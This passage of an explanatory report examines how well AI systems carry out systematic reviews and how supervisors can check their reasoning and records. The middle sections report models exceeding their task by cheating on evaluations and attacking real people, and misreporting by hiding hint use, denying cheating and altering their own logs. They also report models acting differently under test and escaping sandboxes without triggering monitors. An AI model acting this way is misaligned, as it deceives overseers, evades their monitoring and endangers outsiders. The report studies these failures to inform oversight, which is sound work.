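The documents seem to improve the step labels. Yun and colleagues had experts mark 180 steps and compared their marks with two sets of automatic labels. On hard questions, the experts' marks correlated at 0.71 with the document-based labels, but only at about 0.3 with labels based on how often a partial solution led to the right answer, the method many developers use in mathematics. But the 180 steps came from just six questions and, as with Llama's risk-of-bias answers, the model that wrote the labels knew the correct answer.

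An outside test was less favourable. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct medical reasoning and had 86 physicians review the results. In one example, the altered reasoning invents a blood test result but still reaches the correct tumour diagnosis. Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the faulty steps but also flagged many sound ones. Its overall score, which gives equal weight to recognising faulty and sound steps, was 56.1 out of 100. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 75.4.

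Zheng and colleagues then trained their own grader on similar examples, and it scored 86.6. But choosing the solution it rated highest gave worse answers than a simple vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by its scores beat the simple vote in all six, though by at most 1.1 percentage points. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also found that, across 14 fields, graders that scored each step did no better than graders that scored only the answer.

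The new grader caught 97.5% of steps with a wrong number, but only 68.8% of those where the reasoning lacked a safety check and 53.4% of those where it lacked a necessary earlier step. A grader that reads one step after another has little to alert it to a missing step. A written protocol helps with this weakness because a program can check a response against the list of required steps and report any that are missing.

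## Does an AI's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A program can confirm that a response covers every step on a list, but those steps may not have influenced the answer. Similarly, a pupil who copies an answer from a neighbour can write out plausible working afterwards. Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe three ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful to how it reached its answer. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to write something to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe its internal calculation. Or its word choices may carry information that a reader wouldn't notice. Researchers can look for hidden information by rewording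 the reasoning and seeing whether the model does worse. They can also cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes, and see whether the answer changes. To detect justifications written after the fact, they usually plant a hint.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model reads a trial report and rates the randomisation at low risk of bias. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor considers the risk high. The model now answers "high" and explains that the report doesn't say how the researchers concealed the sequence. That may be perfectly true, but the explanation leaves out the professor. Over many questions, the researcher calculates

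faithfulness rate = switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

If 300 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 210 of them, the rate is 70%. This can understate faithfulness, because some answers change whenever the question's wording changes. If 30 of the 300 would have switched anyway, the hint did not cause those switches, so they should be excluded, and the rate becomes 210 out of 270, or 78%.

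According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added cues, such as an answer suggested by an authority, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions for two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length does not indicate openness. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

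Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. Text hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. This may be because Young's hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader. The model may also have changed between the studies.

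The rates also depend on the method used to judge the reasoning. Young had one language model judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. He also tried a method that accepted any reasoning containing certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, combined method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
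| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor, probably because an expert's view can appear in the reasoning without being identified as a basis for the answer. A mention may be enough for a supervisor, since it shows them where to look.

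Models may also acknowledge helpful hints less often than harmful ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A supervisor who investigates only wrong answers would miss most of the unreported shortcuts.

Newer models' written reasoning isn't always more faithful. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, though less of it in its more powerful models. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less faithful in some situations than an earlier model.

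It also matters whether a supervisor can see the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it gave the user. In another 11.8%, it didn't acknowledge the hint in either. Users often can't read the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI provides only summaries of it for several models, including GPT-5.5.

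### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A supervisor doesn't need a complete account of a model's internal workings if the available evidence reveals problems when they occur. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this property monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026), and counts actions and outputs as evidence as well as written reasoning.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show that success in understanding a model's internals does not guarantee success in monitoring its behaviour, or vice versa. In one experiment, a monitor could identify which answers a hint had changed, although seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact cause. In another, they found internal signals that influenced answers about security flaws, but a monitor that had the reference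 answer did no better than always guessing the most common result.

The hint experiments may also make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can follow a hint by copying one letter, which requires no written reasoning. When a task is too hard to do without writing, it is harder for the model to hide what it is doing. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind take this view in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. An experiment cited in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) supports it. Monitoring worked better when an added condition shaped the intermediate reasoning than when a hint mainly affected the final response.

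AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) provides further support. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

The same study weakens the argument because it shows that models need to write less than they used to. Without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors but that this was not intentional.

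This may be a problem for protocols that divide work into small questions, as Ought wanted to do with reviews. Minutes spent on mathematics don't translate directly into minutes spent reading trial reports, but small questions are the ones a model is most likely to answer without written working. It could therefore reach its answer first and produce the explanation afterward.

Written reasoning may also fail to affect a judgement. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how far four models relied on sources. The models responded to methodical-sounding language but hardly distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones, whether or not they reasoned in writing first. A model with this weakness could write a careful paragraph about a trial's methods after the tone of the report had already led it to accept the findings.

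Training that penalises what a model writes in its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to hide a bad intention instead of dropping it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) still recommend monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods, but they ask developers to consider how their decisions will affect this monitoring.

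### Models that suspect a test

Even faithful reasoning shows only how a model behaved when someone checked. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching, 凤凰网 reports.

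A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Anthropic tried to measure whether this suspicion affected behavior, using tools that read a model's internal signals. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), LessWrong contributor cheema reports that the signals linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about what the model would have done without the suspicion.

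Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless during an evaluation but act differently in use. AISI expressed a similar reservation about its own tests, in which neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research.

But suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A supervisor who read the model's reasoning and accepted it would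 have been misled.

This limits what a demonstration can prove about whether a model follows a protocol. A model that carefully screens 50 records in an obvious test may treat record 9,000 of an ordinary job differently. A supervisor would learn more by checking a random sample of ordinary work after the model has finished it, because the choice of records could not have affected how the model treated them.

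### Accounts and records

The methods section of a systematic review is also written by the people being judged. They write it after doing the work, and they want the review published. The audits of published reviews showed that claims to have followed a protocol are often unreliable.

One advantage of a model's written reasoning over a methods section is that it comes before the answer, more like entries in a laboratory notebook. But a methods section mostly reports actions, such as two people screening each record, which the team's working files can confirm. Much of a model's reasoning reports why it reached a judgement, and no ordinary record can confirm that.

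Asking a model afterwards does not reliably reveal how it reached its answer. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI gave models tasks that required them to find a hidden string of characters by hacking within set rules. All five models tried to cheat, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (July 2026). For example, they searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task. When asked, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules.

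The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for these actions, because it adjusts how much it writes at each step. AISI found the attempts with an automated monitor that checked each run's actions as well as its reasoning. In one case, a model given a misconfigured, unsolvable task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. That set off a security alert, which depended only on the model's actions.

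Systematic reviews call for less dramatic records, but these have the same advantage over free text.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls to the model | What information the software supplied for each step | How the model used the information |
| Logged searches | Which query ran, when, and which papers it returned | Whether the query was a good one |
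| Linked quotations | That the quoted words appear in the trial report | Whether they justify the verdict, and whether another passage contradicts them |

A model may write that it judged a trial's randomisation without considering the results, and a supervisor has no way to check this. But if software sends the model only the methods section in a separate call, the results can't influence the answer unless the model learned them in training. A model that picks its own quotations may also choose a verdict first and then look for a sentence to support it. A developer can prevent this by having one call extract the relevant passages and another judge the trial from those passages alone.

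Young cites evidence that such separation helps. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that models reasoned more faithfully when they split a question into subquestions before answering. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into code, which a computer then ran. The code produces the answer, so readers don't have to trust the model's account of that stage. But the model may have translated the question wrongly, and nobody can write code for a judgement such as whether poor blinding exaggerated a benefit.

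Complete records can still be hard to interpret. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the model still refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try in the least protected sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

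The model must not be able to edit the records either. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter their own logs, although their reasoning remained transparent when they did.

A supervisor can also adapt the hint experiment to test a judgement. If a model rates a trial's risk of bias, the supervisor can repeat the assessment with the sponsor's name removed. If the rating changes, the name may have influenced it, whatever reasons the model gave. The supervisor would need to run each version several times, because a model's answers also vary by chance.

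## How well do AI systems carry out systematic reviews?

A log can show that an AI system screened every record, but judging how well it screened them requires a test. In tests on medical reviews, AI systems often match or beat a single human reviewer at screening papers and extracting data. They have done much worse at searching for papers, and at screening in some fields outside medicine. Most screening tests use earlier reviewers' decisions as the right answers, so a system that corrects a reviewer's mistake is marked wrong.

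### What a screening score means

Sensitivity is the share of relevant records that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant records that a screener rejects. In May 2026, Elicit gave figures of 97% and 93% for its software's screening of abstracts. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. The software would keep

0.97 × 100 = 97 relevant records

0.07 × 9,900 = 693 irrelevant records

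The screening would miss three relevant studies and keep 790 records, only 12% of them relevant. A person or software would then have to read those 790 papers in full. For full papers, Elicit reports a sensitivity of 99.5% and a specificity of 70%, which would leave 96 or 97 relevant papers and about 208 irrelevant ones.

Elicit compares its abstract screening with that of pairs of human reviewers, who it says, without citing a source, keep 98% of relevant studies and exclude 69% of irrelevant ones. At those rates, in a set of 10,000 records with 100 relevant studies, a human pair would miss two relevant studies and keep 3,069 irrelevant records, while Elicit would miss three and keep 693. Elicit's claimed advantage is therefore that reviewers have fewer records to read.

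Elicit doesn't explain in the announcement how it measured any of this, but it did describe its test of an earlier version. It took 58 published reviews and had a language model list papers that each had included. For irrelevant papers, it ran the reviews' questions through another search engine and dropped any result that a language model considered too relevant. Sensitivity was 93.6% and specificity 62.8%. Dropping those results kept eligible papers that the reviews had missed from being counted as irrelevant, but it also removed the nearly eligible papers that make screening difficult.

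### Searching

A review can't include trials that its search misses. Elicit says that a single semantic search with its software retrieves 95% of the studies in the final review. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) gave the version available in early 2025 the questions from four completed reviews and let it search and screen. On average, it found 39.5% of the eligible studies, compared with 94.5% for the original searches.

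Across the four reviews, the original teams had included 195 publications. Elicit's search retrieved 104 of these, and its screening then rejected 34 of the 104. Its screening sensitivity was therefore 67%, well below the 93.6% in the company's own test. The software rejected one study that met every criterion because the study scored 4.8 and only scores above 4.8 were accepted. Of the 91 publications that the search missed, 76 were in the database it used. The search probably missed these because the software considered only the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant.

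The current product may do much better, since users can now gather up to 40,000 papers and combine semantic and keyword searches. Even the early version found 11 eligible publications that the original searches had missed.

General-purpose research tools have a different weakness in that they can invent studies. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a framework of human factors in cybersecurity, used Perplexity and OpenAI's Deep Research to look for studies. The researchers checked the 338 results against library indexes and found that 31 of the studies did not exist.

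### Screening

Detailed instructions can help models find far more of the eligible studies during screening. Vector Institute's *Leveraging Large Language Models for More Efficient Systematic Reviews in Medicine* (2025) reports a test on ten published reviews. With a simple prompt, models correctly included 49.0% of eligible records (sensitivity) and correctly excluded 97.9% of ineligible ones (specificity). With a prompt that told them to consider each criterion before deciding, sensitivity rose to 97.7% and specificity fell to 85.2%. Earlier research found a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 79.2% for single human reviewers, who had screened different records.

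*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a closer comparison, between a system called otto-SR and graduate-level researchers. On 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, while the researchers had 81.7% and 98.1%. The two studies are not fully independent, because Christian Cao, a medical student who leads otto-SR according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, also worked on the prompts. As of 2026 the system had not been released, so outsiders can't easily test it.

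Both studies took the original reviewers' decisions as correct, as did a newer study with much less favourable results. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) tested eight recent models on a sample of records from 24 software engineering reviews. On average, these models rejected 59% of the papers that the reviewers had included, compared with 49% for seven older models. GPT-5.5 rejected 59% and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 62%, whereas the much older GPT-4o rejected 36%.

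The newer models were mostly stricter, not worse at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones. Of the papers that Opus 4.7 kept, 75% were relevant, compared with 51% for GPT-4o. But strictness is a poor fit for screening, because reviewers can discard irrelevant papers later, whereas they usually don't see rejected ones again. The Vector Institute's simple prompt had also let through few irrelevant papers and missed many relevant ones, so better instructions might recover many of the lost papers.

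Results depended more on the review than on the choice of model. In the full collection of 34,528 records, models missed between 18% and 85% of the relevant papers, depending on the review. Some reviews had criteria that nobody could check from an abstract, such as where a paper was published. When Huotala and colleagues rewrote unclear criteria for seven of the reviews, results improved only slightly.

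They also tried having each model judge the criteria one by one while a program combined the judgements. This missed about ten more relevant papers per model, out of roughly 360, because small errors add up when a paper must pass every criterion. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that letting a program apply the rules made risk-of-bias ratings more accurate.

None of these models is among the strongest available in December 2026. *ReviewPilot* (2026) reports one of the few tests of a GPT-6 model. Two annotators and the model independently screened 87 biomedical records and 90 on human-computer interaction. On the biomedical records, the model agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other. On the human-computer interaction records, this was true for only one annotator, and the model agreed with the second less than the annotators agreed with each other. The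 samples are small, and the test measured agreement with people, not whether the model judged the papers' eligibility correctly.

### Do AI reviewers share errors?

Two people screen the records of a Cochrane review because one may catch what the other misses. A team could instead use two AI models and have a person settle their disagreements, as *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) did with models from DeepSeek and Mistral. The paper warns that agreement between models shows consistency, not accuracy. If both models reject a relevant paper, no person sees it.

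Standard agreement scores don't show how often this happens. Huotala and colleagues report that agreement between models averaged 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, which, like kappa, subtracts chance agreement but estimates it differently. Suppose two screeners each keep five of 100 records, with none in common. They agree only on the 90 records that both reject, yet their AC1 is 0.89, while their kappa is −0.05.

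Counting the eligible papers that different screeners miss in common is more informative. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) did this for a review of how people interpret one another's gaze. The lead reviewer and several AI systems each screened the same 1,131 records, as did a team of four students who divided them up. The lead reviewer later read 859 of the papers in full and judged 316 eligible. The lead reviewer, the student team and two identical GPT-5.4 runs had each found 82% to 83% of these.

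As individual screeners they look interchangeable, but as pairs they do not. If two screeners' misses were independent, the number of eligible papers that both missed would be about

(misses by the first × misses by the second) / 316

For the two GPT-5.4 runs, that is 55 × 54 / 316, or about 9. They actually shared 40.

| Pair | Eligible papers both missed | Expected if independent | Records kept by either |
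|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer and student team | 6 | 10 | 647 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9 | 648 |
| Student team and GPT-5.4 | 20 | 10 | 648 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 21 | 13 | 820 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 40 | 9 | 548 |

A second run of GPT-5.4 found only 15 of the 55 eligible papers that the first run had missed. Gemini 3 found 34 of them, but using it alongside GPT-5.4 left reviewers with far more papers to read.

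The list of eligible papers was incomplete, because the lead reviewer read only papers that at least one of four screeners had kept: the lead reviewer, the student team, Gemini 3 or the first GPT-5.4 run. That probably doesn't explain the gap between 6 and 40, because any eligible paper that all four rejected would raise the human pair's total and probably the GPT-5.4 pair's too. A more serious concern is that the lead reviewer decided which papers were eligible, and may have favoured their own earlier choices. The pairs without the lead reviewer avoid this problem, and among them the two GPT-5.4 runs still shared about twice as many misses as the other pairs.

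The number of records submitted at once also affected how many eligible papers GPT-5.4 found. It found 82.6% of them when it received the records in files of about 100, but 66.8% when it received all 1,131 together. Smaller groups were not always better, since it found 79.7% when it received the records in groups of ten.

AI systems that review scientific papers also agree only partly with each other. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones six systems caught. Correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 1 would mean that both caught the same errors. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared the scores that reviewers gave 60 papers. Scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49, and scores from human reviewers at 0.14. A second model therefore adds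 less new information than a second person, though the models may have agreed because both were right rather than because they shared errors.

Agreement between different models can still be useful on easy questions. In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) filtered out errors by checking whether several small models agreed, and got over 95% accuracy on simple items.

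Shared errors matter more as more teams adopt the same model. Human reviewers make different mistakes, so a second team that repeats a review has a fair chance of finding a trial that the first missed. If both teams use the same model, the second may miss the same trial and seem to confirm the result.

### Extracting data

*GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in reviews, points out that errors in data extraction are harder to catch later than errors in screening. Someone who reads an irrelevant paper in full will usually notice that it doesn't belong, but a wrong effect size can go straight into a meta-analysis.

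*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) reports the strongest comparison, which took place within six real reviews. Researchers extracted the same data with and without AI assistance, and adjudicators who didn't know which method had been used checked the results. Across 9,341 items, the AI-assisted method was 91.0% accurate, with major errors in 2.5% of items, and the human-only method was 89.0% accurate, with major errors in 2.7%. AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

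The otto-SR study reports a much larger advantage, with 93.1% accuracy for the system and 79.7% for the human reviewers it was compared with. Blinded adjudicators had also rechecked the original reviewers' data here, so the reference standard was better than in the screening test. But the two studies differ mostly in their human scores, which suggests that otto-SR's lead depends partly on which humans it was compared with.

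Elicit reports that its software extracts details of methods, participants and interventions with 96% accuracy. It also cites a randomised noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. According to the company, the software invented 1.0% of data, matching experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points. Its announcement doesn't give the margin, the human reviewers' rate or the number of reviewers.

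The rate of invention also doesn't measure omissions, which may be the bigger problem. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) found in *What level of automation is “good enough”?* that models were mostly right in what they extracted but consistently left out key information. Prompts customised for the task raised the share of information found by up to 15%. Missed items were also the most common error in the six-review comparison, with or without AI.

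Independent tests of Elicit's software have been favourable, but their conclusions are more cautious than the company's. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, by Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, compared data extracted by Elicit and ChatGPT with data extracted by two people. Both tools scored between 88.8% and 92.2% for accuracy and completeness, but seven values, or 4% of the data, were invented. The team proposes that AI replace the second human extractor, who would instead compare the two sets of data. Bianchi and Vogt (2025) concluded that people still need to check Elicit's output, especially for items such as the effect of a treatment.

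These items are among those a meta-analysis depends on most, so average accuracy across all items can mislead. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) describes a test in which eight models together took less than an hour to do work that would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours. Their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the item. A team that wants to rely on AI therefore needs to test it on the items its review will use.

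### Rating risk of bias

How accurately AI models assess risk of bias depends heavily on the assessment tool. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* cites work in which models exceeded 85% accuracy with a modified version of Cochrane's older tool, which relies on finding explicit statements in the text. In another study, which used the newer RoB 2, accuracy fell as low as 57% for individual areas of bias.

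The otto-SR study reports near-perfect agreement with the reference ratings for RoB 2, at 0.98 on Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered ratings. Adjudicators had rechecked the reference ratings, which is a strength. But AC2, like AC1, can be high simply because most trials get the same rating, so this figure can't be compared with the kappa of 0.16 that Minozzi and colleagues found between human raters.

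A model's score also depends on whose ratings count as correct. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the new panel's ratings differed significantly from those of Cochrane's reviewers.

Published tests also lag behind model releases. Lai, Lin and Liu had collected the results for *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* by February 2025 but published them in September 2026. A poor score in such a study is weak evidence about current models.

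### Producing a whole review

A system that does each stage fairly well can still produce a poor review, because mistakes carry over into later stages. *MetaSyn* (2026) tests systems on complete meta-analyses from journals in the Nature Portfolio. One system, using a standard keyword search, included 45% of the studies in the published meta-analyses and got the direction of the effect right in 59% of cases. Its screening decisions were 96% accurate, but high accuracy is easy to achieve when nearly all papers are irrelevant. In the example with 10,000 records, rejecting every record would be 99% accurate.

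The otto-SR team ran a test closer to real use, repeating and updating 12 Cochrane reviews that covered 146,276 records in total. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra studies may have been newer than those reviews. Two people checked every discrepancy, and after their corrections the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

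The choice of standard matters at this stage because the team would have marked at least 50 correct inclusions as errors if it had counted only the original authors' 64 studies as correct. The stage also tested AI and people together, so the three changed results don't show how accurate the system's own conclusions would have been.

### What Cochrane and its partners require

In November 2025, four organisations that support evidence reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. Under it, review authors may use AI but are responsible for that decision and for the finished review. Cochrane explains that they must report their use of AI openly and ensure that it doesn't compromise the rigour of their methods. Flemyng et al. (2025) warn in the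 statement that commercial interests often drive AI development, and that many tools lack proper validation and transparency about their limitations.

The four organisations support a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), which more than 30 people helped to write. Cochrane describes RAISE as three papers: recommendations for practice, guidance on building and evaluating tools, and guidance on choosing and using them. The recommendations give responsibilities to developers and publishing organisations as well as reviewers.

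Reviewers must still decide how much testing is enough. A presentation on RAISE published by the National Academies lists what counts as "acceptable validation" as a question for discussion. On the evidence above, a seller's general accuracy figure would not be enough, because the same models can miss 18% of the relevant papers in one review and 85% in another. A team could have people screen a random sample of its own records, including ones the software rejected, to estimate how many relevant papers the software missed.

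### More reviews or more current ones?

Researchers were already publishing too many overlapping reviews before AI could help write them, and AI makes it cheaper to add more. In the Vector Institute's test, screening the abstracts for a review cost $17 to $157 with AI, compared with $195 to $1,667 when one person did it. Elicit now sells access that lets other software run reviews automatically across thousands of treatments and diseases.

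There is little direct evidence so far that AI has increased the number of redundant or formulaic reviews. A rise in publications wouldn't show that AI was responsible, because the number of reviews was already growing quickly. Researchers would need to compare how often reviews written with and without AI assistance duplicate earlier ones, which requires authors to disclose their use of AI. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) lists the effect of AI on the quality and completeness of finished reviews as largely unexplored.

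The opposing case is that medicine has too few current reviews. Elicit reports that 64.3% of 8,477 systematic reviews published between 2003 and 2024 have never been updated, and that the rest went a median of almost five years between updates. Not every review needs an update, since some questions are settled and others no longer matter. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), the otto-SR team's own website, reports that the system processed the 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which it estimates is about 12 person-years of work. Even if human checking added weeks, teams could update reviews far more often than they do now.

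The same tools can be used to update existing reviews or to produce duplicates. Journals and funders could encourage updates by asking authors to search for existing reviews and justify starting a new one. Cheaper screening would also make it easier to maintain the living reviews that Page and Moher proposed.

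## Should supervisors judge the process, the result or both?

A supervisor who has a log of an AI system's steps and a test of its answers still has to decide how much weight to give each. Employers face the same choice with people. Psychologists have run experiments comparing process accountability, where people have to justify how they reached a judgement, with outcome accountability, where they are evaluated only on the result.

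### People who answer for their methods or their results

In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared accountability for process with accountability for outcomes by having participants judge other people's attitudes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability led to better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events people called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, since it adds pressure but no advice. But *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) notes that people who had to explain their methods also relied more often on irrelevant information.

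The type of task seems to matter. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three experiments in which people made predictions from several cues. In the simple tasks, each cue added a fixed amount to the answer, and process accountability made people more accurate. In the complex tasks the cues interacted, and the advantage disappeared. De Langhe and colleagues think people solve the simple tasks by working out how much each cue matters, which is easier for someone who expects to explain it. In the complex tasks, people rely on their memory of similar cases, and having to explain doesn't improve that. (Patil and colleagues write that outcome accountability did better on the complex tasks, but Hoffmann and colleagues describe the two groups as equally accurate.)

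Hoffmann and colleagues then found that process accountability made no difference to accuracy, even on a simple task. Their participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length and the number of spots. One group had to explain 20 of its 250 practice judgements well enough for someone else to reproduce them. However, everyone also earned money for accurate answers, so the experiment tested adding process accountability to outcome accountability, not replacing one with the other.

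These laboratory results are weak evidence about codified protocols. As Patil and colleagues point out, most participants under process accountability didn't know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think of a method they could defend to anyone, which encourages careful thought. Someone with a written protocol knows exactly what the evaluator wants and may just follow the protocol, even if it is poor.

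A much longer experiment did use written guidelines. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The main participants took a 90-minute course in good forecasting methods, such as checking how often similar events had happened. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, on their use of good methods, or equally on both.

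The score for methods had two equal parts. One measured habits that had gone with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other part, trained forecasters rated how useful each person's written reasons were. To measure accuracy, the researchers used the Brier score,

Brier score = Σ (fₖ − oₖ)²

where fₖ is the probability given to outcome k, and oₖ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. Someone who gave 75% to the event that happened, and 25% to the alternative, would score 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125.

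When Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group, the group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the one judged on both scored 0.30, and the one judged on methods scored 0.33 (lower is better). On a question with two possible answers, the gap between 0.28 and 0.33 is like assigning the right answer a probability of 63% instead of 59%. The gap grew over the season. It was smaller among individual forecasters, and those judged on both did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone.

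In every group, people who reported using the guidelines more often were more accurate, but the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. Perhaps the keenest forecasters both used the guidelines and made better forecasts, in which case rewarding guideline use wouldn't make anyone else keener. Similarly, a developer who notices that an AI model's correct answers tend to contain certain steps could reward those steps and find that the model doesn't become more accurate.

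Judging forecasters on their methods did help the people who read their reasons. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the times they saw reasons from the group judged on methods, compared with 8.2% for the group judged on accuracy, and each change improved their forecasts by about the same amount in both cases. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the group judged on methods. That group also received its scores monthly, while the group judged on accuracy received scores about three times a month.

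*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments, found no clear overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations on the six tasks that the reviewers rated as complex, and process accountability did better by 0.96 on the three simple ones. This fits the forecasting result, but the results varied so much within each set of tasks that the averages are hard to interpret. The review reports following the Cochrane Handbook and PRISMA, but it contains an obvious error. It gives a total of 1,080 participants, while the group sizes in its table add up to 1,362, and two different experiments have identical group sizes of 207 and 215.

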